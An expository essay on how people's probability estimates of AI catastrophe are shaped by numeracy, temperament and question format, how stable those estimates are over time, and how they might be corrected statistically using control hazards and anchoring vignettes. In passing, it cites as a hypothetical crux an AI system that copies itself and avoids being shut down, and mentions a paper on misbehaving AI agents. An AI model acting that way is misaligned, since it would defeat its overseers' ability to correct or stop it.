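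Superforecasters' records don't establish how well they estimate the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that the research programme that identified them aimed to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, which required questions that could be resolved quickly, and never aimed to measure extreme risks. Karger adds that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. Some tournament participants also had trouble with very low probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 9 of 159 forecasters gave natural extinction a probability of exactly zero, even though an asteroid impact could cause it.

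If the second format moved the experts' log-odds even a tenth as much as it moved the graduates', the experts' median estimate for AI would fall from 3% to about 0.8%. If it moved them a quarter as much, the median would fall to 0.1%, below the superforecasters' present figure.

### How poor numeracy can look like temperament

The form of a question can explain why two surveys get different results, but it doesn't by itself explain why two people who read the same words answer differently. Differences in numeracy might explain this, since some people are much better than others at using the lower end of the scale.

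There is little direct evidence on how numeracy relates to stated catastrophe probabilities. Bruine de Bruin and Carman link low numeracy to answering 50%, but they asked people about their own survival, not about catastrophes. High numeracy also doesn't always bring people's views closer together, as the earlier finding on climate change showed.

If people with low numeracy do tend to give answers closer to the middle of the scale, though, they will look gloomy in any survey about rare disasters. The table compares two invented people who read the evidence in the same way. The first has a gloomy disposition, which adds 1 to every log-odds. The second isn't gloomy but finds extreme probabilities hard to express, and so halves every log-odds.

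| What the evidence suggests | Gloomy disposition | Low numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

In the first two rows, both people overestimate the danger, and the person with low numeracy overestimates it more. A survey that asked only about extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids would cover only unlikely events, so differences in numeracy would make its answers correlate. A researcher using factor analysis could easily mistake this correlation for a general tendency to see danger everywhere.

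Reversing the question is a common way to catch people who favour high numbers, but it would not distinguish pessimism from a fifty-fifty answer. Suppose a healthy 40-year-old has no idea how to estimate their chances and answers 50% to every question. They would seem far too pessimistic whether they were asked about their chance of dying in the next ten years or of *surviving* them, because the correct chance of survival is well above 90%.

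### Telling the two apart

Misfortunes that happen to most people, such as catching a cold in the next two years, provide a better test. A gloomy person should put the chance even higher than other people do, while a person whose answers drift towards 50% should put it lower. In the last row of the table, the gloomy person answers 96% and the other person answers 75%.

Researchers can also ask about rare events that are pleasant or harmless. Low numeracy should inflate people's estimates of the chance of winning a lottery jackpot, or of a newborn becoming president, as much as their estimates of the chance of being struck by lightning. Pessimism should raise only the lightning estimate. Because the correct answers are known, researchers can also measure how far each person's estimates are from the truth, which they can't do with questions about AI.

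A third check is to ask about the same catastrophe in several ways. People could give a percentage, then a "1 in X" chance, and then say whether the event is more or less likely than dying from lightning. Morris mentions comparisons like the last one among the methods the institute was testing. A reader's comment under that post suggests having people first pick a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then an exact number. Someone who is more worried than most should give a higher probability than most in every format. If a person ranks near the top of the group when answering in percentages but near the bottom when answering in "1 in X", temperament is unlikely to be the reason.

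Drawing may help people who dislike numbers. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, people watched 100 numbers flash on a screen and then predicted a future sample, either by drawing a chart or by answering standard questions about features such as its median and extremes. Irrelevant details of presentation seemed to affect the drawings less than the answers. An extinction estimate would be harder to draw, since showing a probability of one in a million would take a chart with a million squares.

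Replacing numbers with words does not solve the problem. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes David Gray, an American general who believed that his imprecise language about an operation's chances had contributed to a serious strategic blunder that numbers might have prevented.

Finally, participants could take a short numeracy test, with questions such as how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. If anxious people give higher catastrophe estimates than calm people with the same numeracy score, difficulty with numbers is a less likely explanation. The test should have no time limit, because anxious people may do badly under pressure even if they are good with numbers. Adjusting for their low scores could then hide a real effect of anxiety.

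## How stable one person's estimate is

Temperament changes slowly. If it strongly affects people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, something about those estimates should also stay the same from year to year, though not necessarily the number itself.

### Numbers, ranks and wordings

People's estimates can be consistent in several ways. They may give the same number when asked again. They may keep the same rank, so that someone who gave a higher estimate than most people in 2025 still does in 2026. Or they may give the same answer when the question is worded differently.

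Suppose three colleagues estimate p(doom) at 1%, 5% and 20%. A year of news about AI doubles everyone's odds, and they now say 2%, 9.5% and 33%. All three estimates have changed, but their order and the distances between them in log-odds are the same.

We would expect this pattern if temperament influences estimates. In the four-part model, disposition adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds, so differences between people should persist, but each person's estimate should stay the same only if nothing else changes. A new wording may shift everyone's answers, as it did when the graduates' median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but the gloomiest people should still give the highest ones.

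Stable ranks wouldn't prove that temperament is responsible, because a lasting belief or response style would also produce them. For example, someone who has believed for ten years that nobody can control a machine much cleverer than themselves will stay near the top, however cheerful they are. Unstable ranks are more informative, because a rank that changes every few weeks can't come mainly from a lasting trait.

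The best measure of rank stability is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. Studies that surveyed people twice about AI mostly report medians and the number of people who changed their answers, which are more informative about changes in the estimates than about changes in rank.

### Months of argument

Few participants in the XPT changed their minds, even among the most active, although the Forecasting Research Institute offered money for persuasive reasoning. This may reflect fixed dispositions, but some participants describe having little contact with others' arguments. One recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn.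 About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute's later project, run in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, dealt with some of these problems. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants talked by video call as well as in online discussions. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

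The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the two medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3.

The median of 11 answers is the middle one, so it can stay the same even when many people change their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs. Three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

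The Forecasting Research Institute considered several explanations for the lack of agreement. Misunderstanding was a poor one, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

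The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. The institute calls these "worldview" differences. They concern how the world works and how to reason about it, whereas the worldviews of cultural theory concern how to organise society.

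Personality may have played a part too. The institute thought the sceptics might be more conscientious because they spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the sceptics' diligence has a simpler explanation. Most of them were superforecasters, who are used to long forecasting projects, while the concerned group were experts with other work to do. Neither trait is a form of anxiety, so if these guesses are right, personality affects p(doom) mainly through how people handle unusual arguments rather than how frightened they are.

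Beliefs about what counts as good evidence can keep an estimate as stable as temperament can. Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning will not change their estimate after eight weeks of hearing them. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system that copies itself and avoids being shut down.

The institute asked participants for such "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. To illustrate how much a useful crux might matter, it describes a participant whose estimate is 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of a development that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and would raise it to 29.7% if the development didn't happen. The 25% is the weighted average of the two (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). They could repeat "25%" for years, despite being ready to drop to 6%, because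 the question is still open.

Even so, answering the questions they found would not resolve the groups' disagreement. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions, whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities, to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### One evening and one argument

Other people change their answers much more readily. In March 2026, 89 people gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the Harvard event mentioned earlier. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then challenged him with objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Afterwards, 29 gave a higher answer, six a lower one, and 54 chose the same range. The mean rose by 6 percentage points.

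In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that how much people's views changed depended on how much they already knew about the subject. Their table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
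| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern counts against temperament as the main thing that keeps estimates steady. If it were, newcomers' estimates should have been as hard to move as experts', since newcomers have had their temperaments for just as long. The pattern makes more sense if estimates settle as people hear the arguments and decide what they think of them. The four groups also began with similar estimates, so the experts were not simply more worried people whose estimates had no room to rise.

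Some of the rise may not last. People who have just heard that everyone will die may be afraid, or may think the speaker expects a higher number. The Oxford students' ratings of bad events fell back within a week of their examination. A second survey a few weeks after the Harvard event would have shown whether estimates there fell back too. The wide answer ranges also hide some movement, since a person who went from 42% to 58% would count as unchanged.

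People can also change their answers for no good reason. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven arguments and asked again. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll". In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

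If random changes are as likely to go up as down, the 15% who lowered their estimate suggest that about another 15% raised theirs at random, and that the arguments persuaded the remaining 5% who raised theirs. This calculation is rough, because some people may have lowered their estimate after finding an argument weak. For Harvard, the same calculation suggests that the evening persuaded about 23 people, a quarter of the 89 who answered both times.

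Several details suggest that much of the movement was random. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, probably because hitting the same spot twice is hard. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One person rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

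Estimates also depended on what appeared beside an argument. In a first, smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. People's starting estimates were much lower when they answered using buttons showing ranges than when they used the other formats. The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a reader suggests that people who had started higher moved towards that figure.

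### Asking again after months or years

When people are asked again after months or years, they may have forgotten their first answer, but the world may also have changed. Researchers surveyed machine-learning specialists in 2016 and again in 2019 about when AI would match human abilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports no significant difference between the two groups' overall forecasts, yet the people who answered both times gave later dates in 2019. Individuals can therefore change their forecasts while the group result stays the same. The researchers also tested whether personal characteristics and features of the survey predicted people's dates, and only the framing of the question was significant.

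*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a more recent panel, from a period of fast AI progress. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 AI experts and superforecasters judged how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. After nine months, 74% were within one level of their first forecast, 15% were more than one level higher and 11% were more than one level lower. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

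"Within one level" is a lenient test of stability, since the experts and superforecasters started only 0.36 levels apart. That gap then fell by about half, a much larger relative change than months of argument produced in the adversarial collaboration. The questions were different, and this one was not about catastrophe, but the result fits the earlier sceptics' claim that events would move them more than theory would.

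Respondents had a lot of AI progress to react to. The same survey asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened in April, AI could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and the groups' median forecasts for December were between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

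Bad moods are a poor explanation for a shift like this, because moods vary from person to person and should mostly cancel out in a large panel. Alarming headlines could lower many people's mood at once, but they also tend to appear when something has happened, so the shift could reflect either fear or new information. The test is again whether the change lasts, since fear should fade when the headlines do, while a belief about how quickly AI is improving should remain until new evidence changes it.

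A person can follow the news without needing to change their estimate. Someone who already expected rapid progress in 2024, for example, learned little from seeing it.

An uncertain person may also give different answers on different days without having changed their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts of AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. An expert who thinks something could plausibly happen in 2032 or 2045 might give either date, depending on what they have been reading.

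### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published his calculations in enough detail to show why his estimate changed. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), he took a list of 11 claims that would each contradict the case for doom, such as the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, and gave most of them a probability. Combining these probabilities gave an "inside view" P(doom) of 30.63%.

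Robins thought his original estimate was too high, so he multiplied it by three factors. He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem worried. Together they reduced it to 9% of its original value. He called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Applying them to the odds would have given 3.8%.

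By August 2026, Robins was giving his earlier figure as 3.38%, not 2.76% (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, 2026). Both figures are correct, because he had revised the first post after 11 days. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a conversation with Shapira, he explained that a paper by Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents had led him to cut his probability that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15%.

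| | June 2025, first version | June 2025, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside view | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment | Multiply by 0.09 | Multiply by 0.09 | Give 60% weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% |
| Published p(doom) | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

Most of the final jump came from the adjustment. If Robins had kept his old method in 2026, his new inside view would have given 3.8%. If he had used the new method on his revised 2025 inside view, his estimate would already have been 15.5%. His beliefs about the 11 claims barely changed the result.

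In the new method, Robins changed his judgments as well as his arithmetic. He dropped the factor for unworried insiders partly because he decided he had been naive to trust them, and partly because they had begun to sound worried. He mentions a July 2026 statement, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, that asked the US government to help slow the pace of development. He also dropped the factor for failed predictions of doom, reasoning that nobody could be around to observe a successful one. Shapira had made that argument to him a year earlier, but at the time he only softened the factor slightly.

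Their conversation had also moved his estimate, from 3% to 8%, or about one unit of log-odds. In his 2026 post, he measures the change from 3.38% and leaves out the 8%. Anyone who collected only his published figures would not know that more than half of the change, in log-odds, had happened within weeks of the first post.

Robins's rank changed along with his estimate. In 2025 he was below the AI researchers' median of 5%, and in 2026 he was slightly above their mean of 16.2%. Temperament can't explain that change unless his personality changed a great deal in 14 months, but it could still have influenced which adjustments seemed reasonable to him. Before doing any calculations in 2025, he believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and the three factors brought him back into that range. Robins says his intuition agreed with the result because he had already been thinking along those lines.

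He told Shapira that his 95% range ran from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%, so every figure he has published falls within it.

The superforecasters to whom Robins gives 60% of the weight have been much steadier. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2.13% in the XPT, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and 2.4% in the 2026 survey that Robins cites. The two groups may not have had the same members, but the figure is surprisingly steady given that AI advanced faster between the two surveys than the XPT's participants had expected. These forecasters may think that killing a tenth of humanity would be hard for any AI, in which case faster progress needn't change their answer much.

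Recent news can also lower a person's estimate. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, another writer's estimate fell from 5% to 1%. The writer questioned, among other things, whether companies could afford to keep expanding AI's supply of chips and energy. A reader complained that it was hard to see how the listed considerations justified such a drop.

### How unstable answers weaken a correlation

If people's answers vary from day to day, studies will underestimate how closely their settled views are related to temperament. Suppose an anxious woman usually says 10% and a calm man usually says 3%. If they take the survey on a day when she says 4% and he says 8%, their answers will count against a link between anxiety and p(doom).

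The size of this effect, which statisticians call attenuation, depends on the reliability of both measures. Here reliability means the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from lasting differences between them. The formula is:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between trait anxiety and settled log-odds is 0.3. A good anxiety questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.8, and a single p(doom) answer might have a reliability of 0.5, though that figure is a guess. The observed correlation would then be 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.19. Anxiety would seem to explain 3.6% of the variance instead of 9%, and a study would need about 215 people instead of 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

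Averaging several p(doom) answers from the same person reduces random variation. If the errors on different days are unrelated, the average of two answers has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would then rise to 0.22 with two answers and 0.24 with four.

Measured reliability depends on the time between the two answers. People who answer again after five minutes may just remember what they said, which makes their answers look more reliable than they are. After a year, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, and the formula would count these changes as error. An interval of a few weeks with no major AI news would be best, though such weeks were rare in 2026.

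The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If someone fills in both questionnaires after a bad night, they may report more anxiety and a higher p(doom) than usual. The observed correlation could then be *higher* than the true one. Measuring anxiety and p(doom) a few weeks apart, as suggested earlier, would avoid most of this problem.

Because of attenuation, temperament could matter somewhat more than surveys suggest, but a strong effect is unlikely. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.1 would imply a true one of 0.16, and anxiety would still explain only 2.5% of the variance in settled estimates. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.1, p(doom) answers would need a reliability of just 0.05. Answers that unreliable would be almost random, and two groups giving them would not have stayed more than five log-odds units apart through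 eight weeks of argument.

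## Using unrelated hazards to adjust an AI estimate

Someone who gives high probabilities for plane crashes, lightning deaths and asteroid impacts may have a high p(doom) for the same reason, whatever they know about AI. A researcher could correct for this by measuring how high the person's estimates for other hazards are, working out how much of their AI estimate is associated with them, and subtracting that amount. Epidemiologists and survey researchers make similar corrections. The difficulty is in the assumptions rather than the arithmetic, which takes only a few lines.

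### The procedure

A *control hazard* is a hazard unrelated to AI that a researcher uses to measure a person's disposition. The adjustment has five steps:

1. Ask everyone in a group for the probability of an AI catastrophe and of several control hazards.
2. Convert all the answers to log-odds.
3. Average each person's log-odds over the control hazards, and express the result as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean. This is the person's control score.
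4. Find the straight line that best predicts AI log-odds from control scores across the group, a technique known as linear regression. Its slope is the correlation between the two, multiplied by the standard deviation of the AI log-odds.
5. Multiply each person's control score by the slope, subtract the result from their AI log-odds, and convert back to a probability.

In one line:

> adjusted log-odds = stated log-odds − (correlation × standard deviation of AI log-odds × control score)

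Suppose Clara puts p(doom) at 20%, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Her control score is 1.5, the correlation is 0.4, and the AI log-odds have a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting 0.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.2 from her log-odds leaves −2.59, so her adjusted estimate is 7%.

This calculation assumes that the whole correlation comes from disposition. If half of it comes from evidence that bears on both AI and the control hazards, only 0.6 should be subtracted from Clara's log-odds, which gives an adjusted estimate of 12%. If all of it comes from shared evidence, her estimate should stay at 20%.

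The adjustment can also raise an estimate. If Clara's control score were 1.5 standard deviations below average, her 20% would become 45%. The reasoning is that someone so calm about other hazards must have found the case against AI very persuasive.

All these inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the original 7% would be 4%.

### Flu vaccines and injuries

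Epidemiologists use a closely related method. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of whether flu vaccination keeps elderly people out of hospital. Vaccinated people had a 17% lower risk of going to hospital with an injury, and an 18% lower risk of going to hospital with flu after the flu season, when little virus was circulating. A flu vaccine can't prevent injuries, so the vaccinated people must have differed from the others in some other way, probably by taking more care of their health.

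Injuries here are a *negative control outcome*, an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that has the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026).

For AI, the "treatment" is what a person knows about AI, the outcome is their p(doom), and the hidden cause is disposition. Their estimate for lightning is the negative control outcome. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned about catastrophe. If the more familiar experts also gave higher estimates for lightning deaths, reading about AI could hardly be the reason, and we should suspect that the two groups differ in temperament or in how they use numbers.

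That comparison only detects a bias, whereas the five-step procedure tries to remove it. Bots and colleagues report that epidemiologists widely support using negative controls to detect bias, but they warn that correcting an estimate requires further assumptions, and that the correction may be invalid if these are wrong.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that a negative control may fail even to detect bias when two biases cancel out. For example, a gloomy forecaster who habitually writes very small numbers could have an ordinary control score.

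### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people use the same answer scale differently. The economist Amartya Sen noted that Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical care and low longevity, has one of the lowest rates. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes this example and proposes a way to measure such differences in standards. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several invented people described in short *anchoring vignettes*.

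King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five people described in vignettes had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Moses, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with the same respondent's ratings of the vignettes, instead of using the raw answers, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

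A vignette for adjusting p(doom) estimates would describe an invented hazard. Respondents might read that a dam above a town has a crack, that dams of this type fail about once in 2,000 years, and that two inspectors disagree about whether the crack matters. They would then estimate the chance that the dam fails within ten years. All respondents have the same information about the dam, so a person who gives an unusually high estimate is probably gloomier than the others or uses numbers differently.

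The method requires two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the question of interest. This may fail if someone whose friends often ask for their p(doom) has thought about that number for years but answers the question about the dam quickly. The second, vignette equivalence, is that people understand each vignette in the same way.

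Vignette equivalence has proved the weaker of the two assumptions. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) tested widely used health vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries, and similar ones on another 4,528. The results were encouraging for response consistency, but people in different countries and social classes took the same description to mean different levels of health. They suggest, for example, that a character's yearly visit to the doctor may look like sensible prevention in a rich country and a sign of illness in a poor one.

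The dam question could fail in the same way. Two people may read the same sentence about dam inspectors and disagree about whether the inspectors are any good, and each may well think the same of the people who inspect AI as of dam inspectors.

### Evidence that bears on several hazards

The most serious assumption behind the subtraction is that no evidence bears on both AI and the control hazards. Suppose Clara has spent years studying how governments handle new technologies and has concluded that they usually act too late. She therefore gives high estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The procedure treats her high control score as a sign of anxiety and subtracts it from her p(doom), even though the score reflects what she has learned.

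Geneticists have run into this problem when measuring the activity of thousands of genes in different samples. Differences between laboratories and batches contaminate the measurements, and researchers use control genes to estimate the contamination. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, warn that the contamination may be correlated with the effect a researcher wants to study, in which case removing the contamination can also remove that effect.

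The correlation between estimates for the control hazards and estimates for AI doesn't show how much of it is due to disposition. In Clara's case, the correlation of 0.4 is compatible with any adjusted figure from 7% to 20%. A researcher needs outside information about why estimates for different hazards rise and fall together, and there is little evidence on that.

### Dispositions that affect only some hazards

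The subtraction also assumes that a disposition shifts a person's log-odds equally for every hazard, or at least that its effect on the controls roughly predicts its effect on the AI estimate. Several traits might not meet this assumption.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT guesses that openness to unorthodox ideas may be the largest influence on whether people accept arguments for expecting extinction this century. If that is right, openness would raise estimates for AI but not for lightning, because recognizing the danger of lightning takes no unusual openness. A control score based on ordinary accidents would therefore not capture openness at all.

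The adjustment can also miss the effect of cultural worldview, because worldview can raise a person's estimates for some hazards and lower them for others, leaving their average unchanged. If someone who fears factories but not crime thinks of AI as a kind of factory, their adjusted AI estimate will still include the effect of their worldview.

Difficulty with extreme probabilities compresses answers towards 50% rather than shifting them all by the same amount. For example, the person with low numeracy described earlier halves every log-odds when answering. They correctly believe that two control hazards have probabilities of 0.1% and 5%, and they believe that an AI catastrophe has a probability of 20%.

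| | Belief | Stated answer | Log-odds of stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control hazard A | 0.1% | 3.1% | −3.45 |
| Control hazard B | 5% | 19% | −1.47 |
| AI | 20% | 33% | −0.69 |

Their answers for the two controls are 2.46 units too high on average. Subtracting the full 2.46 from their answer about AI gives 4%, which is much further from their belief of 20% than the 33% they wrote down.

With two anchors, a researcher can correct for compression as well as for a shift. King and colleagues give a simple formula for this, in which *y* is the answer of interest and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the answers for the anchors:

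> position relative to the anchors = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

For this person, the formula gives (−0.69 + 3.45) / (−1.47 + 3.45), or 1.39, so AI is 1.39 times as far above hazard A as hazard B is. Converting back with the true log-odds of A and B recovers the 20%. The formula assumes answers contain no random error, so a real study would need more than two anchors.

### Noise in the control score

A control score is an imperfect measure of disposition. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use an invented example to show why this matters. Swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales both rise in hot weather, and in simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature constant reduced the correlation to −0.02, but holding constant people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only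 to 0.33. A careless analyst would conclude from the remaining correlation that ice cream contributes to pool deaths. This mistake occurred in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

A bigger sample makes the mistake *more* likely, because the leftover correlation is real and a large study will detect it. In one scenario that Westfall and Yarkoni examine, with modest correlations, 3,000 people and measures with a reliability of 0.4, researchers would wrongly find a separate effect 48% of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate would be 16%, still more than three times the nominal 5%.

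Suppose researchers test whether reading about AI safety raises p(doom), when in fact it has no effect but gloomy people read more about the subject. Disposition correlates at 0.3 with reading and at 0.5 with AI log-odds, so reading and AI log-odds correlate at 0.15. If disposition accounts for only half of the variance in control scores, adjusting for those scores reduces the correlation to about 0.08, not to zero. With 1,600 participants, the researchers would have a roughly 90% chance of wrongly concluding that reading raises p(doom), even after this adjustment.

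Asking about more hazards makes the score more reliable, but it doesn't separate the influences that the answers share. Ten control hazards may give a score with a reliability of 0.81, as in the earlier example, which measures how well the score captures whatever the answers have in common. If half of that is a habit of using large numbers, adding a hundred hazards will also measure the habit more precisely.

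Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate relations between underlying traits while allowing for measurement error. When a measure's reliability is unknown, they suggest running the analysis with a range of assumed values and checking whether the conclusion changes. For p(doom), the range of assumed reliabilities should be wide.

As another remedy, epidemiologists add a *negative control exposure*, something that can't affect the outcome but shares its hidden causes. In the flu study, Shi and colleagues suggest a record of annual check-ups, which reflects how people look after their health but doesn't prevent flu. For an AI estimate, the control might be whether a person usually buys travel insurance.

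Suppose that, among people who know equally much about AI, those who buy travel insurance average 0.2 log-odds units higher on the control hazards and 0.3 units higher on AI. Then a one-unit difference in disposition on the control hazards corresponds to a difference of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, units on AI. Random errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in these averages, so they don't shrink the ratio as they would shrink the slope of an ordinary regression. However, the ratio is meaningful only if travel insurance has no connection with either kind of estimate except through disposition, and wealth could easily create one.

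### The average person as the standard

The subtraction compares Clara with the rest of the group, so it can't correct an error the whole group shares. If everyone's disposition adds one unit to their log-odds, nobody's control score will reflect it.

The adjusted figure also depends on the comparison group. Clara's answers may be 1.5 standard deviations above average among professional forecasters but half a standard deviation below average among people who work on existential risk. If the correlation and spread are the same in both groups, her adjusted figure would be 7% when she is compared with the forecasters and 27% when she is compared with the people who work on existential risk, even though her temperament and the papers she has read are the same.

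Hazards with known frequencies can help a researcher judge whether a group overestimates the risk from AI, because the researcher can compare the group's answers about those hazards with the actual frequencies. If a group overestimates the frequency of plane crashes tenfold, it may be overestimating the risk from AI too. But the error may come from the form of the question, which changed the college graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. A group that overestimates tiny probabilities when answering in percentages may not overestimate a probability of 20%.

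### Choosing control hazards

Shi and colleagues give three criteria for a good negative control outcome: the treatment must not affect it, it must have the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest, and it must not be too rare for a study to detect anything. In an opinion survey, agreement causes the same problem as rarity, because if everyone gives the same answer about a hazard, researchers can't use those answers to tell who is gloomy. The table ranks five candidates from best to worst by these criteria.

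| Control hazard | Could beliefs about AI affect the estimate? | Is there room for disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from an asteroid | Barely, though AI might help to deflect one | Some, because few people know the rate |
| A major plane crash within a year | Slightly, through autopilots and cyberattacks | Some, though records are easy to find |
| Death from lightning | No | Very little for anyone who looks up the figure |
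| A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | Yes, since AI could help people design pathogens or vaccines | A great deal |
| Nuclear war | Yes, since AI could change how states detect and respond to attacks | A great deal |

The hazards that best reveal disposition also tend to share the most evidence with AI. Temperament should have little effect on estimates for the best-documented hazards. Two well-informed people should give nearly the same figure for lightning however differently they feel about thunderstorms, and if they don't, one of them has probably misremembered the figure or misplaced a decimal point. Temperament can affect estimates of nuclear war much more, since no table of frequencies exists. But without one, people have to rely on broad beliefs about how states behave and whether institutions work, and they use the same beliefs to think about AI.

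The road hazards in the Pew Research Center survey that Rafe and colleagues analysed partly avoid this, because people have to judge for themselves how bad speeding is in their community. But speeding is worse in some places than in others, so a high rating may just mean that someone lives beside a fast road.

Asteroids seem the best compromise, but someone who avoids very small numbers could get a high control score. In the XPT, an answer of about 1% for extinction from natural causes was at the 95th percentile, which on a bell curve is 1.6 standard deviations above average. Someone who treats 1% as the smallest number anyone would write could therefore get about the same control score as Clara. That habit doesn't affect a p(doom) of 20%, which is far from the bottom of the scale, but the procedure would still cut it to about 7%.

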